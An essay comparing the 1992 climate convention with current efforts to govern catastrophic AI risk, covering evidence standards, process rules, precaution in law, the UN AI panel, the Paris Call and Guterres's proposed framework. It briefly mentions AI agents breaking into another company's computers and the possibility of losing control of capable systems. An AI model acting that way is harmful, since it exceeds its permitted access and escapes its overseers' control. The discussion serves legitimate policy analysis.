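| Accepted theory | Strong for the first degree or so, weaker once clouds come in | Weak: Nordhaus raised his own figure fourfold by guesswork | Weak: nobody can calculate the danger from a model's measured properties |
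| Forecasting record | Almost none: the best-known forecast was four years old | None | Some for capability, none for catastrophe |

In 1992, climate science met one of the three standards, and only for the warming itself. The IPCC did not estimate the probability that warming would cause a catastrophe, and any estimate would have been a guess. It is therefore unfair to demand a justified probability of catastrophe for AI on the assumption that governments had one for climate.

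Governments in 1992 had a calculation that established which way the temperature would go, and a sceptic could check it. People who worry about AI have no such calculation, so they cannot say that their evidence is as good as the evidence was then, though they can point out that governments acted without knowing how much harm to expect.

### Two different rules

Two rules often get mixed up in this debate:

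- Governments should make no policy until someone has observed the harm.
- Governments should impose no costly restriction until someone has justified the probability of the harm.

Some politicians have come close to the first. In 2024 several members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions from the developers of the largest models. They objected, in a letter that Casper and colleagues quote, that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

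Under the first rule, governments could not have adopted the climate convention in 1992, because no scientific body had yet attributed any of the observed warming to people, let alone any damage. They also could not have adopted the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which came two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. Anyone who thinks those treaties were sensible has to reject the first rule.

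The second rule, which is roughly Narayanan and Kapoor's, would probably have allowed the convention. Its definite duties were to count emissions, run some kind of programme and report on it. These cost little, and most would have been worth having even if climate sensitivity had turned out to be low. Many European governments wanted binding emission targets as well. Some estimates put the cost of such targets to the United States at 1 to 2% of national output, and nobody could justify a probability for the damage they would prevent. A government that followed the second rule might well have refused binding targets and signed the convention without them, as George Bush did.

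The convention is a good precedent for registering powerful AI models, reporting incidents and meeting regularly to review the evidence. It does not support a halt to AI development, because governments in 1992 agreed to nothing comparable, though there may be other good arguments for a halt.

They could fairly answer that the convention's record counts against the second rule. Worldwide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two-thirds since 1990. A rule that permits only cheap measures until the evidence is good may permit too little, particularly if the harm is hard to undo.

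### Demands for evidence as a way to delay

Casper and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction. They call a rule "substantive" if it limits what developers may do with AI and "process" if it governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They argue that a poor understanding of the science can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, since process rules produce the missing evidence.

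They list fifteen process measures, including registering models, having outsiders assess risks, documenting how to shut a system down and protecting employees who report violations. By their count, the European Union had nine fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one.

This puts them closer to their opponents than their tone suggests, since the two sides mostly agree on process rules. They criticise a 2024 article, which Narayanan also signed, for asking that risks meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". But a duty to register a model is not highly committal, so it would not have to meet that standard. In *Science* in 2025, Bommasani, Narayanan and other researchers argued that evidence should inform AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster.

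They disagree more about motives. Casper and colleagues charge that industries ask for evidence in order to delay, and they point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen signatories had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. That is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it does not show that the article was wrong. Honest scientists also ask for more evidence, as the IPCC's own scientists did in 1990.

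A better test of sincerity is whether people who ask for evidence also support gathering it. The Bush administration does fairly well, since it spent heavily on climate research and accepted a duty to report. A company that calls the risks of AI speculative but opposes outside testing does badly.

The test matters more for AI than it did for climate. Anyone with the right instrument could measure carbon dioxide, but AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models and have a reason not to create more. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns companies against writing down possible dangers, because an opposing lawyer may later find the document. If nobody requires companies to look for problems and record what they find, governments could wait a long time for evidence. In this respect, the convention's reporting duties are a stronger precedent for AI than they first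 appear.

Companies may still object that reporting leads to restriction. Casper and colleagues answer that if it does, it will be because people found the reports convincing. The convention's history makes the objection harder to dismiss. Its review clause led to the Berlin Mandate within three years and to binding targets in Kyoto two years after that, before anyone had much new evidence about the damage. A framework is meant to be a first step, so someone who believes the later steps would be a mistake has a reason to resist it, even if it requires little.

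### Theory and modelling as evidence

In the California report on frontier AI, Bommasani and colleagues defend early action on different grounds. They argue that evidence includes theory, simulation and comparison with past cases as well as observed harm. For example, they write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage.

Governments can be right to act on a predicted danger before it is detected, as they did in 1992. But the example of a nuclear explosion supports acting early on climate more than on AI. Physicists could predict such an explosion because they had measured how uranium atoms split and how much energy each one releases. The prediction that carbon dioxide would warm the Earth had a similar basis, which the argument that AI models will acquire dangerous goals lacks.

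One of the three historical case studies by Bommasani and colleagues concerns the energy industry. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, oil companies and their trade association commissioned or carried out research on warming, and Exxon's scientists projected it with 63 to 83% accuracy by one later measure. The companies stressed uncertainty in public. Bommasani and colleagues call the internal evidence "conclusive", which is too strong, because nobody could have known at the time that the projections would turn out as well as they did, and in 1990 the IPCC still could not detect the human effect. The case does show that a company can know more than it tells the public, and that independent assessors might have narrowed the gap.

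Case studies of this kind are also biased, because people choose them after the harm has arrived. Tobacco and fossil fuels are famous cases because the warnings were right. A fair test would include feared technologies that proved safe, and would measure how often early warnings of similar quality came true. Bommasani and colleagues include cases in which rules worked well, such as seat belts and building codes, but the danger was real in those cases too. They acknowledge that no two cases are entirely parallel.

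They make the modest recommendation that policymakers focus on marginal risk (the danger AI adds to what existing tools such as search engines already make possible), transparency, outside assessment and reports of harm. They also argue that chances to act can pass. The designers of the early internet, for example, built it for a small group of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a student's program infected 5 to 10% of all connected computers within a day, but by then much of the design was hard to change. This resembles the argument in the climate debate that each new coal plant made later emissions cuts more expensive.

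### Precaution as a legal duty

The lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They say precaution has grown from a rule in environmental treaties, such as Article 3.3 of the climate convention, into a general principle of international law. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people from some threats, not just to avoid killing them. If they are right, a state could not excuse inaction by pointing out that scientists disagree.

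The first part of this argument is contested, and Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether precaution was a general rule of law. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend toward making it one.

Even if they are right, the duty would give governments little guidance on how much to do. Article 3.3 did not specify this for climate change, and a general principle would be vaguer still. A state could claim to have met the duty by funding a testing institute. The legal argument is more useful for challenging a government that refuses to do anything than for guiding one that is willing to act.

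### Where the comparison is disputed

#### People and physics

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids, which are a purely physical system. Climate does not fit neatly on either side, because warming also depended on how much coal people would burn, which physics could not predict. The IPCC used scenarios for what people might do and physics for how the atmosphere would respond. AI researchers can write scenarios too, but they have no equally reliable way to predict what would follow from them.

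#### What would happen without a policy

Another reader commented below Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that there is no clear baseline for measuring the effect of an AI safety policy. With climate, one can describe a world without any policy, because a company gains nothing for itself by emitting less carbon dioxide. But an AI company works on control even without a policy, because it wants its product to do what customers ask.

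This is a problem for anyone who uses survey figures to argue about policy. Suppose one forecaster thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10% if governments do nothing and 1% if they act, and sees an 80% chance that they will act. The forecaster's overall estimate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. A second forecaster thinks the risk is 2.8% whatever governments do. Both give the same answer in a survey, but the first thinks government action lowers the risk by nine percentage points, while the second thinks it makes no difference. A government needs to ask forecasters separately for the risk if governments act and the risk if they don't.

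The baseline for climate was less clear-cut than the comment implies. Companies save fuel to save money, and the IPCC's "Business-as-Usual" scenario wrongly assumed that many countries would ignore the Montreal Protocol. AI companies do have a commercial reason to make models obedient, but it is weaker for rare failures and harm to outsiders than for failures that customers notice. OpenAI did not stop its agents from breaking into another company's computers, despite having strong commercial reasons to do so.

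#### Speed

The convention entered into force 39 months after its negotiating committee was created in December 1990. In that time, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose by roughly 3 to 4 parts per million, or about 1%. If the length of task that AI models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 1,800-fold in 39 months. The trend can't be relied on for that long, but negotiators who took as long over AI would end up writing rules for systems very different from those that existed when they began. In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told delegates in Geneva that companies were deploying AI faster than anyone could keep up with, including the people who build it (UN, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

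AI develops faster than the climate changes. This is a reason for governments to start early, because they may have no time to negotiate once the harm is clear. It is also a reason to doubt the method of 1992, when governments agreed on principles first and left the hard commitments for later. But evidence about AI also arrives faster, so governments may learn a lot by waiting a year, as they could not with climate evidence in 1990.

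#### Reversibility

The best physical argument for early climate action was that carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time. AI has no exact equivalent, because a company can withdraw a faulty model the same day if it still controls the model. But it cannot recall a model it has published for anyone to download, and losing control of a very capable system would by definition be hard to reverse.

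Each year that governments waited to act on climate added a little to the eventual warming, so they could estimate the harm from delay. With AI, waiting may do no harm until a dangerous system exists and a great deal afterwards, and nobody knows when that point will come. Governments could make delay safer by requiring companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, which would be much easier than taking carbon dioxide back out of the air.

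#### The cost of restraint

Cutting emissions in 1992 would have required millions of firms and households to change what they did, because the economy ran on fossil fuels. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so supervising those companies is a far smaller task. Testing and reporting cost little compared with what they spend on development, and Casper and colleagues note that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this testing and reporting.

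Nobody can say what medicines or other benefits people would lose if AI were slowed down. In the climate debate, economists at least had energy prices to work from, and they still disagreed about both the cost and the method. For AI, the benefits are about as uncertain as the harm.

#### Rivalry between states

A country that cut its emissions alone risked losing some industry to its competitors, but one that slows its AI companies alone may also fear falling behind in military power. Druzin and colleagues describe how the arrival of strong Chinese models intensified the AI race. Leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

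In one respect, though, countries have a stronger incentive to prevent AI accidents than to cut emissions. The benefits of emission cuts go mostly to other countries, but a country that prevents an accident with its own AI systems may protect itself first, since its own networks and citizens are often the nearest. This gives it a selfish reason to require basic precautions, whatever its rivals do. That reason is weaker for measures that would slow its AI development.

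### What AI policymakers have borrowed

#### A scientific panel

The clearest example of AI policy borrowing from climate policy is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025 together with a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that the panel draws inspiration from the IPCC. He worried that President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might endanger the panel, but UN India reported that the UN later appointed its members.

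The AI panel differs from the IPCC, whose summaries governments approve line by line. That process is slow but makes it awkward for governments to disown the result. The AI panel consists of individual experts, who can work faster, but governments have less of a stake in what they write.

In June 2026 the AI panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a UN timeline. In 1990 the IPCC was certain that greenhouse gases would warm the Earth, whereas the AI panel has so far described only a possibility, which is probably all that the evidence supports.

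Bommasani thinks AI scientists still lack a way to work out what they agree on, as opposed to summarising what they have published. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, provide one and learn from the IPCC, which assigns fixed likelihoods to the terms it uses. But the IPCC adopted that practice only after the convention. The 1990 report that governments relied on had no such scale, so governments can start negotiating without one. A more serious worry, which Bommasani acknowledges, is that NeurIPS depends on the AI industry for much of its funding.

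#### Framework conventions

AI already has a framework convention, adopted in May 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Druzin and colleagues describe the convention as the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI, but add that it does not address extinction. Its drafters kept its principles general so that states could apply them flexibly. The drafters of the 1992 climate convention did the same, but they also set an objective, a reporting schedule and a date for the first review.

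Other proposals stay closer to the climate model. In 2024 Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, writing for a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges. States would agree on broad aims first and add protocols on particular dangers later. No government has yet opened negotiations on such a treaty. The first meeting of the Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was not intended to produce one, according to GDN Online. In December 1990, by contrast, the General Assembly explicitly instructed its climate committee to negotiate a treaty.

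#### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 France announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents and ways to shut systems down. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

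The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) justifies cooperation much as governments did in 1992. It calls the risks "inherently global" and says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone. Companies signed it alongside states, which did not happen with the convention. That makes sense when a few companies control the technology, but it also means that the text contains only what those companies would accept.

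#### Guterres's call for a framework

Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres asked UN members to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He was speaking in Barbados at the close of a special summit on AI safety. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to have credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Guterres did not say the framework had to be a treaty.

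The meeting was held in Barbados, which belongs to the alliance of small island states that pressed for early action in the 1991 climate talks. Participants from poorer countries asked for help as well as safety, as developing countries had in those talks. They proposed regional pools of computer chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power.

Many governments are now interested. At the General Assembly in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But Guterres's timetable for an AI framework is very ambitious. He wants it finished 27 months after the creation of the AI panel. The climate negotiators had held only their first session 27 months after the General Assembly endorsed the IPCC in December 1988. Guterres leaves office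 at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so he will not be there to push for the framework.

#### The commitments compared

| | Climate convention, 1992 | Paris Call, 2026 | Guterres's proposal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Almost every state | Six countries and ten companies | All UN members, if they agree |
| Legal force | Binding treaty | Voluntary declaration | Undecided |
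| Main commitments | Count emissions, adopt policies, report | Outside testing "where appropriate", incident alerts, means of shutdown | Common safety measures, testing and oversight |
| Limit on the activity | A non-binding aim of 1990 emission levels by developed countries | None | None proposed |
| Next step | Compulsory review at the first conference | No deadlines | A framework within a year |
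| United States | Ratified in 1992 | Did not sign | Has made no commitment |

Critics rightly called the convention weak in 1992, but it bound states to more than any worldwide agreement on the catastrophic risks of AI does today. The American government has preferred a national arrangement. The Brussels Times reported that in September 2026 President Trump brought together leading executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation.

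The review clause, which set a date for governments to reconsider targets, would be the most useful part to copy. For AI, the interval would have to be months rather than years. Such a clause would impose almost no burden, and governments could accept it whether they thought the danger large or negligible.
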